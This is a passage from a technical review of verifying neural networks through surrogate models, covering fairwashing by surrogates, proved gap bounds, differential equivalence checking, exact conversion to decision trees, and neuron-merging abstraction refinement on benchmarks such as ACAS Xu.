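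An unfair model can have a fair-looking surrogate because many different surrogates match a model about equally well. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest computing the range of unfairness among all surrogates above a given fidelity. If the range is wide, one fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence that the model is fair.

The same concern applies to safety proofs. A team that extracts 50 trees and presents the one that passes verification has selected that tree for passing, even if the team acted in good faith. Reporting how many of the equally faithful trees pass would be more informative.

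An honest surrogate can mislead too. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), consider a surrogate that answers yes for a share T of the people to whom the network answers yes, and for a share F of those to whom it answers no. If T and F are the same in both groups, then

surrogate's gap = network's gap × (T − F).

Suppose that, in both groups, the surrogate returns a positive for 95% of the inputs the network classifies as positive (T = 0.95) and 5% of those it classifies as negative (F = 0.05). A gap of 0.20 between the groups' positive rates in the network then appears as 0.18 in the surrogate, so imperfect imitation alone makes the network look fairer than it is.

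Deliberate fairwashing is easier to detect because the surrogate has to favour one group and disfavour the other, so T and F differ between groups. Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector that compares them between groups. In their experiments, companies that tried to evade it could not get the surrogate's gap below 0.10. But some difference between groups is normal for any imperfect surrogate, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that detection can't completely eliminate fairwashing.

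### Claims that need only an average

Agreement rates do suffice for some claims, namely those about rates or averages over the same distribution that the testers sampled. A fairness gap is a good example. If the surrogate and the network disagree on a share d₀ of one group and d₁ of the other, the network's gap is at most

surrogate's gap + d₀ + d₁.

Suppose testers find no disagreement between the surrogate and the network among 20,000 people from each of two groups. With at least 90% confidence for both limits together, the disagreement rate in each group is at most 0.00015, so the network's gap between the groups exceeds the surrogate's by at most 0.0003. If the models instead disagree on 5% of each group, the network's gap could be 0.10 larger than the surrogate's. A fidelity of 95%, which would count as high in many papers, therefore supports only a weak claim about fairness.

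A bound on a spam filter's error rate is another claim of this kind. If the surrogate has a known error rate and the filter disagrees with the surrogate on at most 0.015% of messages, the filter makes on average at most three more mistakes per 20,000 messages than the surrogate does. Most users would accept that, and a proof covering every possible message would be a waste of effort.

An average agreement rate isn't enough to show that something never happens, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. It also isn't enough when somebody can choose the inputs. A spammer who finds one message that a spam filter wrongly accepts can send it a million times, however rare such messages were in the test sample.

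## Proving a limit on the difference for every input

Using a surrogate to prove that a network never does something requires a connection between the two models that holds for every input in the domain. A gap bound, which is a proved limit ε on the difference between their outputs, provides that connection. If ε is small enough, a proof about the surrogate also applies to the network.

### The transfer rule

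Let f be the original network, g the surrogate and X the domain. Suppose the property is that the output stays below a limit τ. If

- |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X, and
- the surrogate's margin, τ − g(x), is greater than ε for every x in X,

then the network satisfies the property on all of X. The proof takes one line:

f(x) = g(x) + (f(x) − g(x)) < (τ − ε) + ε = τ.

Suppose a network sets a car's acceleration, which must stay below 2.0 m/s², and its output is proven to differ from the surrogate's by at most 0.3 m/s² for every input. If a verifier proves that the surrogate's output never exceeds 1.6 m/s², then the network's output never exceeds 1.9 m/s², which is below the limit.

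If the surrogate reaches 1.9 at some input, the check fails, even though the surrogate itself is safe. The network's output at that input could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.2, so the surrogate alone can't show whether the network violates the property. If the surrogate reaches 2.4, the network outputs at least 2.1 there and therefore violates the property.

If the result is undecided, one option is to run the network on the surrogate's worst input, which may expose a violation. The other options are to find a smaller ε, perhaps with a better surrogate, or to verify the network directly on the inputs where the surrogate's margin is too small.

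For a property with several outputs, the verifier enlarges the set of forbidden outputs by ε in every direction and checks that the surrogate stays out of the enlarged set. Comparing two scores requires a margin of 2ε, because each of the network's scores can differ from the surrogate's by up to ε. Suppose a surrogate scores "brake" at 3.0 and "continue" at 2.5. With ε = 0.2, the network scores "brake" at 2.8 or more and "continue" at 2.7 or less, so it still brakes. With ε = 0.3, the network could score "brake" at 2.7 and "continue" at 2.8, which would reverse the order.

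The value of ε has to come from a proof. The largest difference in a test sample is only a lower limit on the true maximum, because the difference could be larger on an untested input. Bounds on the difference add up when someone simplifies a network in stages. If each of two stages changes the output by at most 0.1, the final model may differ from the original by as much as 0.2.

The rule covers one decision at a time. In a control loop, small differences between the surrogate and the original network can build up from step to step, so a bound on the difference at each step needs a further argument to cover the whole run.

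### A network that computes the difference

One way to find ε is to build a third network whose output is the difference between the other two. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression*, construct it as follows:

1. Place the two networks side by side and feed both the same input, with no connections between them.
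2. If the surrogate has fewer layers, pass its values along unchanged until the larger network has caught up.
3. Add a final layer that subtracts the surrogate's outputs from the original network's.

The merged network outputs exactly f(x) − g(x), so any verifier that can bound a network's outputs can compute ε. If the verifier over-approximates, ε is larger than the true maximum difference but is still a valid bound.

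Xiang and Shao tried this on 27 of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each original has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and each surrogate has two hidden layers of 10. The property to verify was that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The table shows six of the 27 cases.

| Network | ε | Direct verification | Surrogate check | True status | Result from surrogate |
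|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N16 | 0.0013 | 12.2 s | 0.28 s | Safe | Safe |
| N33 | 0.0254 | 94.1 s | 0.20 s | Safe | Safe |
| N13 | 0.0369 | 185.9 s | 0.66 s | Safe | Undecided |
| N12 | 0.0890 | 504.1 s | 0.26 s | Safe | Undecided |
| N21 | 0.1838 | 151.4 s | 1.30 s | Safe | Undecided |
| N17 | 0.0018 | 3.2 s | 0.74 s | Unsafe | Undecided |

Verifying the surrogates proved 18 of the 27 networks safe and left nine undecided. Direct verification found that six of those nine were safe and three were unsafe. Among the safe networks, the surrogate succeeded whenever ε was 0.0254 or less and failed whenever it was 0.0369 or more. The three unsafe networks had small values of ε, but no gap bound could have proved them safe. Replaying the surrogates' counterexamples on those networks might have exposed the faults.

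The surrogates reduced the total verification time by only about 19%, although Xiang and Shao conclude that the reduction was large. Checking all 27 surrogates took 13 seconds, compared with 2,238 seconds for verifying the original networks. But the nine undecided networks still need direct verification, and they account for 1,792 of those 2,238 seconds.

Even that figure overstates the time saved, because the surrogate times cover only the final check. Xiang and Shao don't report how long they took to compute ε or train the surrogates. If these steps took more than 16 seconds per network on average, the surrogates saved no time. The benefit would also be smaller with current verifiers, several of which settle every ACAS Xu question in the annual competition within its time limit.

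### Why the gap is hard to bound

The merged network contains every neuron of the original, so computing ε means verifying a network even larger than the one that was too hard to verify. The surrogate makes the final check easy, but the hard part is now bounding its difference from the original.

Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than ε on every input in the domain. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, as ordinary verification is.

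The proof turns the question of whether a network can ever produce a forbidden output into a comparison of two networks. We copy the network and attach an extra part to the copy that adds ε to the output when the output is forbidden and less than ε otherwise. The original and the modified copy then differ by ε for some input exactly when the original can produce a forbidden output. A tool that quickly decided ε-equivalence for every pair of networks would therefore also solve every verification problem quickly.

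Top-1 equivalence, which requires two classifiers to choose the same class on every input, is also coNP-complete, so comparing classes instead of scores doesn't avoid the difficulty.

These are worst-case results. Some pairs of networks are easy to compare, and the practical question is which ones. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method that treats every pair alike. It writes both networks as constraints on the same input variables and adds the constraint that their outputs differ by at least ε. If an SMT solver shows that the constraints can't all hold, the networks are ε-equivalent. The method is exact, but it couldn't handle networks of the size usually used to recognise handwritten digits.

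### Following the difference layer by layer

General-purpose verifiers often give poor bounds on a merged network because they don't preserve how closely the values in its two halves are related. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 10, one network computes 1.00x, and the other computes 0.98x. The true difference is 0.02x, which is at most 0.2. A verifier that bounds each network separately gets ranges of 0 to 10 and 0 to 9.8, which show only that the difference is at most 10.

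Differential verification, which Paulsen and colleagues introduced in 2020, bounds the difference directly at every layer. If the two networks have values u and v at some layer, and the next layer multiplies them by weights W₁ and W₂, then

W₁u − W₂v = W₁(u − v) + (W₁ − W₂)v.

The first term carries forward the difference so far, and the second adds the effect of the different weights in this layer. When the weights are similar, both terms stay small. (If the layers add different constants, the difference between the constants is added too.)

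Suppose the second layer of the example multiplies by 2.00 in one network and by 2.01 in the other. The difference so far is between 0 and 0.2, and v is between 0 and 9.8. The new difference is therefore between −0.01 × 9.8 = −0.098 and 2.00 × 0.2 = 0.4. The true maximum is 0.302. Computing each network's range separately would give a limit of 20.

The ReLUs are harder to handle. If corresponding neurons are on in both networks, the difference passes through unchanged. If both are off, it becomes zero. If either can be on or off depending on the input, the verifier may have to approximate, but the error is limited because the difference after the ReLUs always lies between zero and the difference before them.

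Teuber and colleagues built this approach into VeryDiff, the tool they presented with their 2024 result on top-1 equivalence. VeryDiff sends three zonotopes through the layers together, one for each network's possible values and one for the difference. A zonotope preserves linear relationships between values, so the bounds are usually tighter than in the hand calculation above. If the final bound is too large, VeryDiff cuts the domain in half and repeats the analysis on each half.

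They tested it on pruned networks, which have had some of their neurons or weights removed. The table shows the number of comparisons in which each method proved the networks ε-equivalent.

| Networks compared with the original | Comparisons | VeryDiff | VeryDiff without tracking the difference | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu with 5–30% of neurons removed, ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 149 | 121 |
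| Digit classifier with 5% of neurons removed, ε = 1 | 701 | 352 | 23 | 175 |
| Digit classifiers, pruned and retrained, ε = 1 | 3,200 | 484 | 106 | – |

On ACAS Xu, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on the comparisons both could prove. However, Teuber and colleagues ran every tool on a single processor core with a two-minute limit, and α,β-CROWN normally benefits from a graphics processor.

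Tracking the difference hardly mattered for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, because VeryDiff could split the domain into small enough pieces without it. For the digit classifier, which has 784 inputs, tracking the difference raised the number of proofs from 23 to 352.

Many of the remaining comparisons failed because the networks actually differed. VeryDiff found inputs where the difference exceeded the 0.05 limit in 153 of the 306 ACAS Xu comparisons. Among the pruned and retrained digit classifiers, it proved 484 comparisons, refuted 310, and left about three-quarters undecided.

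Teuber and colleagues point out that the available equivalence tools do not rigorously account for rounding errors. This matters most when ε is tiny, so a careful user would require a margin somewhat larger than ε.

When a verifier can't settle a problem, it splits the problem into cases, usually by treating one neuron's "on" and "off" states separately. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that improves this splitting for two runs of the same network on slightly different inputs. Its tool, SABRE, picks a pair of corresponding neurons, one from each run, and treats positive and negative differences between them separately.

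Knowing the sign of the difference before the ReLUs helps because a ReLU can't reverse it. If the difference could have either sign, a verifier that uses straight-line bounds has to include combinations that can't occur, such as a positive difference that becomes negative. Once the sign is known, the bounds can exclude them.

SABRE solved more of the 817 problems about image classifiers and ACAS Xu networks, and did so faster, than methods that split on individual neurons. It is still incomplete, so it can fail to prove something true. The same kind of split should work for a surrogate and its original if their neurons correspond, but Fukuda and colleagues tested only two runs of one network.

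### When only the chosen class matters

Differential verification helps much less with top-1 equivalence. Suppose a verifier has proved that class A's lead over class B differs by at most 0.1 between two networks. If A leads by 0.5 in the first network, it leads by at least 0.4 in the second. But top-1 equivalence also covers inputs where A's lead in the first network is almost zero. For those inputs, the bound allows B to lead by almost 0.1 in the second network, which would change the answer.

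Making the bound ten times tighter doesn't solve this, because a lead can be even smaller. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference slightly reduced the number of top-1 proofs, from 1,433 to 1,401 on one set of digit classifiers and from 895 to 885 on another. The extra calculation took time that VeryDiff could have spent cutting the domain into smaller pieces.

They therefore propose a weaker property, δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires the two networks to choose the same class only on inputs where the first network's confidence is at least δ. Confidence is the probability that the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, assigns to the chosen class.

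A high confidence guarantees a lead. If class i has score zᵢ and probability at least δ, every other class has a total probability of at most 1 − δ between them. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is e raised to the difference in scores, so for every other class j,

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

At δ = 0.9, the lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If each score differs between the networks by less than half this lead, or about 1.1, the second network must choose the same class.

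Teuber and colleagues tested this on small networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. VeryDiff completed the proof for 77 of 1,600 comparisons, while α,β-CROWN did so for 18. VeryDiff also found counterexamples for 1,427, partly because pruning had cut the accuracy of several networks from about 75% to below 50%.

When the first network is the original, δ-top-1 equivalence transfers a property proved for the surrogate's chosen class to the original on every input where the original is confident. It gives no guarantee on other inputs. For a network that detects pedestrians, those uncertain inputs may be the most dangerous, so a safety claim would need another argument for them. The transfer holds even when the original is confident and wrong, because the surrogate chooses the same class and that choice has been proved to satisfy the property.

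### When the detour saves work

The cost of the surrogate route can be compared with the cost of direct verification. Suppose that

- direct verification takes time D per property,
- checking the surrogate takes time S per property,
- undecided cases still require a share u of the direct verification time, and
- training the surrogate and proving the gap bound takes time G, once.

For K properties, the surrogate route is faster if G + K(S + uD) is less than KD, or

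K > G / ((1 − u)D − S).

In Xiang and Shao's experiment, D averaged 83 seconds and S about half a second, while u was 0.8. Each surrogate check therefore saved 16 seconds on average. If computing ε had taken as long as one direct verification, the surrogate would have saved time overall from the sixth property onward. This assumes that the other properties behave like the one in the experiment and that ε holds across the domains of all the properties.

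Reusing one bound for many properties is therefore one good reason to use a surrogate. It works best when the properties share a domain and the surrogate satisfies most of them by a wide margin. If the margins are usually small, u stays high and the saving disappears.

The other good reason is that the two networks have similar weights, because differential verification can then make G small. Pruning a few neurons, or storing the weights with fewer digits (quantisation), leaves most of the network intact. In tests on networks that classify grains of rice, Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference typically made VeryDiff more than 100 times faster when the total difference in weights was below 20. The speedup shrank as the difference in weights grew, and was smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two.

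But networks with similar weights are often similar in size too, so the surrogate may be almost as hard to verify as the original. Removing more neurons makes the final check easier but the gap harder to bound. Removing only 5%, for example, makes the gap easy to bound but doesn't make the final check much easier. A surrogate saves the most work when it is much simpler than the original but still close enough for a tool to bound the gap with little computation.

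This tension matters less when someone has already verified the original and wants to deploy the smaller network. The guarantee then needs to pass from the original to the smaller network, and a bound on their difference works equally well in that direction.

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) instead reuses the original network's proof to verify the compressed network. A verifier's proof often shows that certain combinations of "on" and "off" neurons can't occur in a violation. MUC-G4 reduces each combination to the smallest set of neurons that still gives a contradiction, then checks whether the same set gives a contradiction in the compressed network. If it does, the verifier can skip every case that contains it. In tests on ACAS Xu and digit classifiers, much of the old proof remained valid and verification was faster.

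### Students trained from scratch

A distilled student usually starts from random weights and often has fewer layers than its teacher. Neurons in the same position in the two networks therefore have no particular relationship, so subtracting their weights achieves nothing and differential verification loses most of its advantage.

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues tested such students in 2021 with a tool called NNEquiv, which doesn't need similar weights. It works as follows:

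1. Send the set of inputs through the first network, splitting the set whenever a neuron could be either on or off.
2. Send each resulting piece of the input set through the second network, splitting it further in the same way.
3. On each final piece, both networks are linear formulas. Find the largest difference between them with a linear program.

To save time, the tool approximates some neurons and splits them only if the proof fails. It also avoids building a merged network, because padding the smaller network with extra layers would lose the advantage of its small size.

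One study compared two ACAS Xu networks with smaller student networks and with retrained networks of the same size, using ε = 0.05 and a three-hour time limit.

| Comparison with the original | NNEquiv | Earlier method based on integer programming |
|---|---|---|
| First network, smaller student | 85 s | No answer |
| First network, retrained at the same size | 167 s | No answer |
| Second network, smaller student | 109 s | 320 s |
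| Second network, retrained at the same size | 327 s | No answer |

So a student trained from scratch can have a useful gap bound, and its smaller size seems to help. But these proofs cover limited regions of the input space. The researchers trained the networks to be likely to be equivalent in some regions, and chose region sizes that were hard for the basic version of their tool. A tighter bound also takes longer to prove and may be false, as it was for the second student, which was not within 0.005 of its teacher.

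The retrained networks show how much differential verification depends on similar weights. An early differential tool quickly compared networks whose weights, after rounding, differed by about 0.00009 on average. On the retrained networks, where the average difference was 0.48, the same tool was much slower than NNEquiv when ε was 5 or less, and it ran out of time at smaller values of ε.

Xiang and Shao's results were mixed. Some of their ACAS Xu surrogates were within 0.01 of the originals, despite having only 20 hidden neurons instead of 300. In another test, they trained a surrogate of the same size to imitate a randomly generated network with 250 hidden neurons, and the bound on the difference was 26.1. Such a bound is useful only for properties that the surrogate satisfies by a margin of more than 26.1.

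More inputs make the problem harder. In the later VeryDiff experiments, NNEquiv didn't prove any of the 701 comparisons for the digit classifier with 784 inputs, although only 5% of its neurons had been removed.

Distilled language models are much larger than anything in these tests. In *Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions*, Vengertsev and Sherman (2024) compared BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, with distilled versions called TinyBERT that have 14.5 million or 67 million. They couldn't map the internals of one model onto the other, so they compared confidence on individual inputs. They required the typical difference in confidence (the root mean square over the training data) to be at most 0.05.

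The distilled models met this requirement on three of six language tasks, and on the other three only after the researchers adjusted the training settings. On one task where the distilled model failed at first, the overall spread of confidence looked similar in the two models, and the researchers found the problem only when they compared the models input by input.

The comparison also leaves out inputs on which the two models choose different classes. An average over training data is weaker evidence than a bound on the gap between the models, and the distilled models sometimes failed even the comparison of averages.

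On this evidence, a limit can be proved for students trained from scratch when they have only a few inputs and the domain is limited. For larger students, choosing a reduction method that comes with its own guarantee makes more sense than training first and hoping to prove a small gap afterwards.

### Certificates that allow a few exceptions

A single unusual input can make a bound on the gap useless. *SimCert*, by Li, Song and Li (2026), requires the two networks to be within ε of each other only on a share γ of the domain, such as 99.99%. If the surrogate satisfies a property with a margin greater than ε everywhere, the original network satisfies it on at least that share.

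SimCert first uses differential verification to find two linear formulas, one always below the true difference and one always above it. For pruned networks, it puts a dummy neuron with output zero wherever a neuron is missing, so the layers line up. It then treats the inputs as independent random numbers and bounds the chance that either formula goes beyond ε.

Earlier work on probabilistic robustness used Hoeffding's inequality for this last step, which depends only on the range of each input. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also accounts for how much the formula varies. Compressed networks usually differ from their originals by a fairly steady amount, so the variance is low and the bound is often tighter.

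Li and colleagues illustrate the improvement with one input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The difference between the networks' outputs lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the networks are within ε on 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's raises this to 23.6%. The upper formula never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is below about −0.56, so the two formulas guarantee 77.8%, and both inequalities are very cautious. The inequalities become useful with hundreds of inputs, when the exact calculation is harder.

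For an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons, they measured how far 30 randomly chosen pixels could vary before the guarantee failed.

| Neurons removed | ε | Proved for every input | Proved for 99.99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.439 |

Allowing exceptions on 0.01% of inputs increased the permitted variation by 9% to 20%. That is a modest gain for giving up a guarantee about every input, since the exceptions could include all the dangerous inputs. The percentages also depend on the assumption that every pixel varies independently and evenly around one particular image, but real images don't vary this way.

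Sampling is an alternative that takes little computation and relies on the same assumption. If 30,000 random inputs produced no difference above ε, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that the networks are within ε of each other on at least 99.99% of inputs. SimCert removes the 5% chance that the sample was misleading, but it requires access to both networks' weights, and the networks' layers must correspond. Li and colleagues leave distilled networks to future work.

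## Building a surrogate that is equivalent to the network or covers its behaviour

One can compute a surrogate from the original network's weights, using steps that guarantee how the two models are related, instead of training one and then trying to bound how much it differs from the network. Some methods produce a surrogate that gives the same output as the network on every input. Others produce one whose output is never lower than the network's, so any upper bound proved for the surrogate's output also holds for the network's.

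### Writing a network as a tree

Suppose a network reads one sensor value x, between 0 and 1, and opens a valve when its output y is above 0.6. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − ½), y = 2h₁ − 4h₂.

Since x is never negative, h₁ always equals x. The other neuron, h₂, is off up to x = ½ and on above it. The network therefore has two linear regions:

- For x ≤ ½, y = 2x, so the valve opens when x > 0.3.
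- For x > ½, y = 2x − 4(x − ½) = 2 − 2x, so the valve opens when x < 0.7.

An equivalent tree first tests whether x ≤ ½. If so, it then tests whether x > 0.3; otherwise, it tests whether x < 0.7. Its four leaves give the network's output for every x.

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, automate this for networks that choose from a list of actions. Their algorithm starts with all possible inputs and treats each branch as follows:

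1. Look for a neuron that is on for some of the branch's inputs and off for others. If there is one, split the branch at the point where it switches.
2. If no neuron switches within the branch, each action's score is a linear formula. If different actions win on different inputs, split the branch where two scores are equal.
3. If one action wins everywhere, make a leaf with that action.

Linear programs answer these questions, so the algorithm creates only branches that some input can reach. With several inputs, each question tests a weighted sum, which makes the result an oblique tree. (Chang and colleagues call it a soft decision tree. That name usually means a tree that blends the answers of several branches, but theirs sends each input down a single path.)

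The tree provably chooses the same action as the network on every input, so a verifier can check the tree while the network runs the real system.

### Faster proofs for two controllers

Chang and colleagues converted neural network controllers for the CartPole and MountainCar tasks into trees. Each conversion took less than a minute. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network for MountainCar over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast for CartPole over 25 steps.

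The tree is easier to verify because it gives the solver fewer unknowns. Encoding a network requires an extra variable for every hidden neuron, and a condition that the neuron is either on or off, at every time step. A tree relates the action directly to the input.

These speedups come from a method that computes a box of possible states every step or two. When the researchers put all the time steps into one problem, even tiny models became too hard to verify as the number of steps grew. Within a limit of 60,000 seconds, they could verify a MountainCar network with one hidden neuron for at most 38 steps and its three-leaf tree for at most 64. For CartPole, they could not get past ten steps with either the networks or the trees.

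The researchers ran both models through the same solver, which they had built from general-purpose parts. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether verifying the tree would beat running a specialised network verifier, such as α,β-CROWN, on the original network.

### How quickly regions multiply

As x goes from 0 to 1, the valve network's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If that output feeds into a second copy of the same two neurons, the new output rises and falls twice. Each additional copy doubles the number of linear pieces, so ten layers (20 neurons) give 1,024 pieces, and 30 layers (60 neurons) give more than a billion.

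The output crosses 0.6 once on each piece. With 30 layers, the valve therefore switches between open and closed more than a billion times as x goes from 0 to 1. An equivalent tree needs at least one leaf for each interval between switches, no matter how it is built.

This example matches a general result by Guido Montúfar, restated in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), that the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth but only polynomially with its width. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) likewise found in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* that M neurons can represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves.

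Chang and colleagues' limit on the size of their trees is also polynomial in the network's width, but the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers, doubling the width multiplies the limit by 16 for MountainCar, which has two inputs, and by 256 for CartPole, which has four. The limit is useless for a camera image with thousands of pixels, because the exponent would also be in the thousands.

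### Why no conversion is fast for every network

Even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, there is probably no polynomial-time algorithm for building an equivalent tree. Such an algorithm could only produce trees of polynomial size, which a verifier could check by solving one linear program per leaf. Building and checking the tree would therefore determine in polynomial time whether the network violates a property, and that problem is NP-complete even with one hidden layer.

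Exact conversion can still work well on particular networks, and it can produce a small surrogate for every network if the surrogate doesn't have to be a tree. In *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*, Preto and Finger (2026) translate ReLU networks into Łukasiewicz logic, where a truth value can be any number from 0 to 1. They write separate formulas for each neuron and link them with shared variables, so the translation has polynomial size and takes polynomial time. Their previous method listed the network's linear regions first and could take exponential time.

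The hardness argument also applies here. The translation is small because it leaves the hard part to the solver, and a solver that could always check these formulas quickly could also verify every network quickly.

### Faster ways to list the regions

When a network has few enough regions, a verifier can list them and check each one without building a tree. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that starts in one region, finds its sides, and crosses each side into the neighbouring region. The tool explores separate groups of regions in parallel and lists regions more than 150 times as fast as competing tools.

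Hyperlyve checks networks that serve as Lyapunov functions, which must be positive everywhere except at the system's target. The network is linear within each region, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and checking the corners shows whether the condition holds throughout the region. A second check uses the system's exact equations of motion to determine whether the function decreases as the system moves.

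In one example, a network with eight neurons has 256 possible on/off patterns but only 16 regions. Ten of the regions contained violations, which Hyperlyve returned as counterexamples for further training. By repeating this cycle of checking and training, Yarbrough and colleagues proved stability for systems that the leading verifiers can't currently handle.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, present RENTT, a tool that saves time by leaving out regions that no training example reaches. On three small datasets, its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden neurons raised to the power 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier exact method. Monke and colleagues estimate from RENTT's trend that it would need between 3 and 30 minutes for a network with 10,000 hidden neurons.

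RENTT builds branches only for regions that contain training examples. Within those regions, the tree matches the network for every input, not only the training examples. An input in any other region has no branch, so a proof about the tree doesn't cover it. Anyone who uses such a tree as a surrogate has to show that its regions fill the whole domain, or add the missing ones.

### Merging neurons that behave alike

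The surrogate can also be a smaller neural network. Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, merges neurons in the same layer that always have the same value. The method borrows the idea of bisimulation, which computer scientists use to show that two systems match step by step. Neurons can share a group if they have

- the same activation function,
- the same added constant, and
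- the same total weight from each group in the layer before.

Suppose neurons p and q always have the same value v. In the next layer, neuron r computes ReLU(p + 3q) and neuron s computes ReLU(2p + 2q). Both equal ReLU(4v), so r and s can merge too. The smaller network has one neuron in place of p and q, one in place of r and s, and a weight of 4 between them.

Prabhakar's algorithm finds the groups by first putting similar neurons in each layer together, then splitting any group whose members receive different totals until no such group is left. The result is the smallest network that this kind of merging allows. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, which doesn't conflict with the hardness of verification because it may not shrink the network at all. Prabhakar acknowledges that many networks have few neurons that can be merged exactly.

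An approximate version lets the constants and total weights within a group differ by up to δ. With δ = 0.2, for example, neurons with incoming weights of 0.8 and 1.0 can merge. The surrogate is then no longer equivalent to the original network, so a property transfers only if the surrogate satisfies it with enough margin to cover the error.

Prabhakar's limit on that error grows quickly with depth. For ReLU networks, each layer can multiply the error so far by

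2 × (neurons in the layer) × (largest weight).

With 50 neurons per layer and weights of at most 0.5, the factor is 50, so an error in one layer could be 2,500 times as large two layers later. The paper's final formula contains (2/a)ᵏ, where a is half this factor and k is the number of layers, but its derivation gives (2a)ᵏ. Prabhakar reports no experiments, so it's unclear how much approximate merging shrinks real networks before the limit becomes useless.

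### Merging neurons so that the output can only rise

To prove that a network's output never exceeds a limit, we can verify a surrogate whose output is at least as high as the network's on every input, even if the two are not close everywhere. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build such a surrogate by merging neurons that affect the output in the same direction.

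A single neuron may raise the output through one connection and lower it through another. The method therefore first splits each neuron into as many as four copies. Every copy has the same incoming weights as the original neuron but keeps only some of the outgoing ones, so that

- its outgoing weights all have the same sign, and
- raising its value always pushes the output the same way, either up or down.

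This step leaves the network's output unchanged but can make the network up to four times as large. Any two neurons of the same type in the same layer can then be merged. For each neuron in the previous layer, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights if increasing the original neurons' values raises the network's output, and the smaller if it lowers the output. Each of its outgoing weights is the sum of the two corresponding original weights. Merging this way requires non-negative incoming values, which ReLUs always produce.

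Suppose inputs a and b are both between 0 and 1, and a network computes

y = ReLU(a − 2b) + ReLU(4a − b) + ReLU(2a − 3b).

We want to prove that y never exceeds 10. Raising any of the three neurons raises y, so they can all merge. The largest incoming weights are 4 for a and −1 for b, and the outgoing weights add up to 3, so the surrogate is

3 · ReLU(4a − b).

The check fails because the surrogate outputs 12 at a = 1, b = 0. On that input the original network outputs 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, so the counterexample is spurious and the surrogate needs refinement.

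The method splits off the neuron that merging has distorted most. It multiplies the change in the neuron's incoming weight by the change in its value on the counterexample. For the first neuron, the weight on a rose from 1 to 4 and the value rose from 1 to 4, which gives 3 × 3 = 9. The third neuron scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the second scores 0. Splitting off the first gives

ReLU(a − 2b) + 2 · ReLU(4a − b).

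This surrogate never exceeds 9, so the original never exceeds the limit of 10, and the proof needs only two neurons instead of three. If the limit had been 8, the method would have had to split again, which would have restored the original network. If it had been 6, the first counterexample would also have been a counterexample for the original network.

This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It always terminates if the underlying verifier does, because only a finite number of splits are possible.

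### What merging gained on collision-avoidance networks

Elboher and colleagues added merging to the verifier Marabou and tested it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 20 hours per question. Some questions were about whether a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away, and others were about robustness to small changes in the input.

| | Distant aircraft | Robustness |
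|---|---|---|
| Questions | 90 | 900 |
| Settled by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Settled with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average neurons in the final surrogate | 385 | 104 |

The median times cover only questions that both versions answered. Each original network has 310 neurons, including inputs and outputs, so the average surrogate for the questions about distant aircraft was larger than the original. The initial splitting can expand a network to about 1,200 neurons, and refinement had restored many of them. These surrogates were still much easier to verify than the originals.

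On robustness questions, merging was hundreds of times faster in a typical case but settled 88 fewer questions. A sensible compromise would be to try the surrogate for a few minutes, then switch to the original network if there is no answer. These results show how much merging helped one older verifier, but they don't show that current verifiers still need it for ACAS Xu.

In the experiments, it also almost always worked better to start with a very crude surrogate, made by merging as many neurons as possible until each hidden layer had four or fewer, than to stop merging once the surrogate violated the property on a set of sample inputs. The crude surrogates needed more rounds of refinement, but each check was quick.

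### Replacing neurons with a range

A newer method from the verification tool CORA avoids the fourfold expansion. It computes a range for each neuron's value over the domain and groups neurons with similar ranges. It then removes each group and adds an interval to the next layer that covers everything the group could have contributed.

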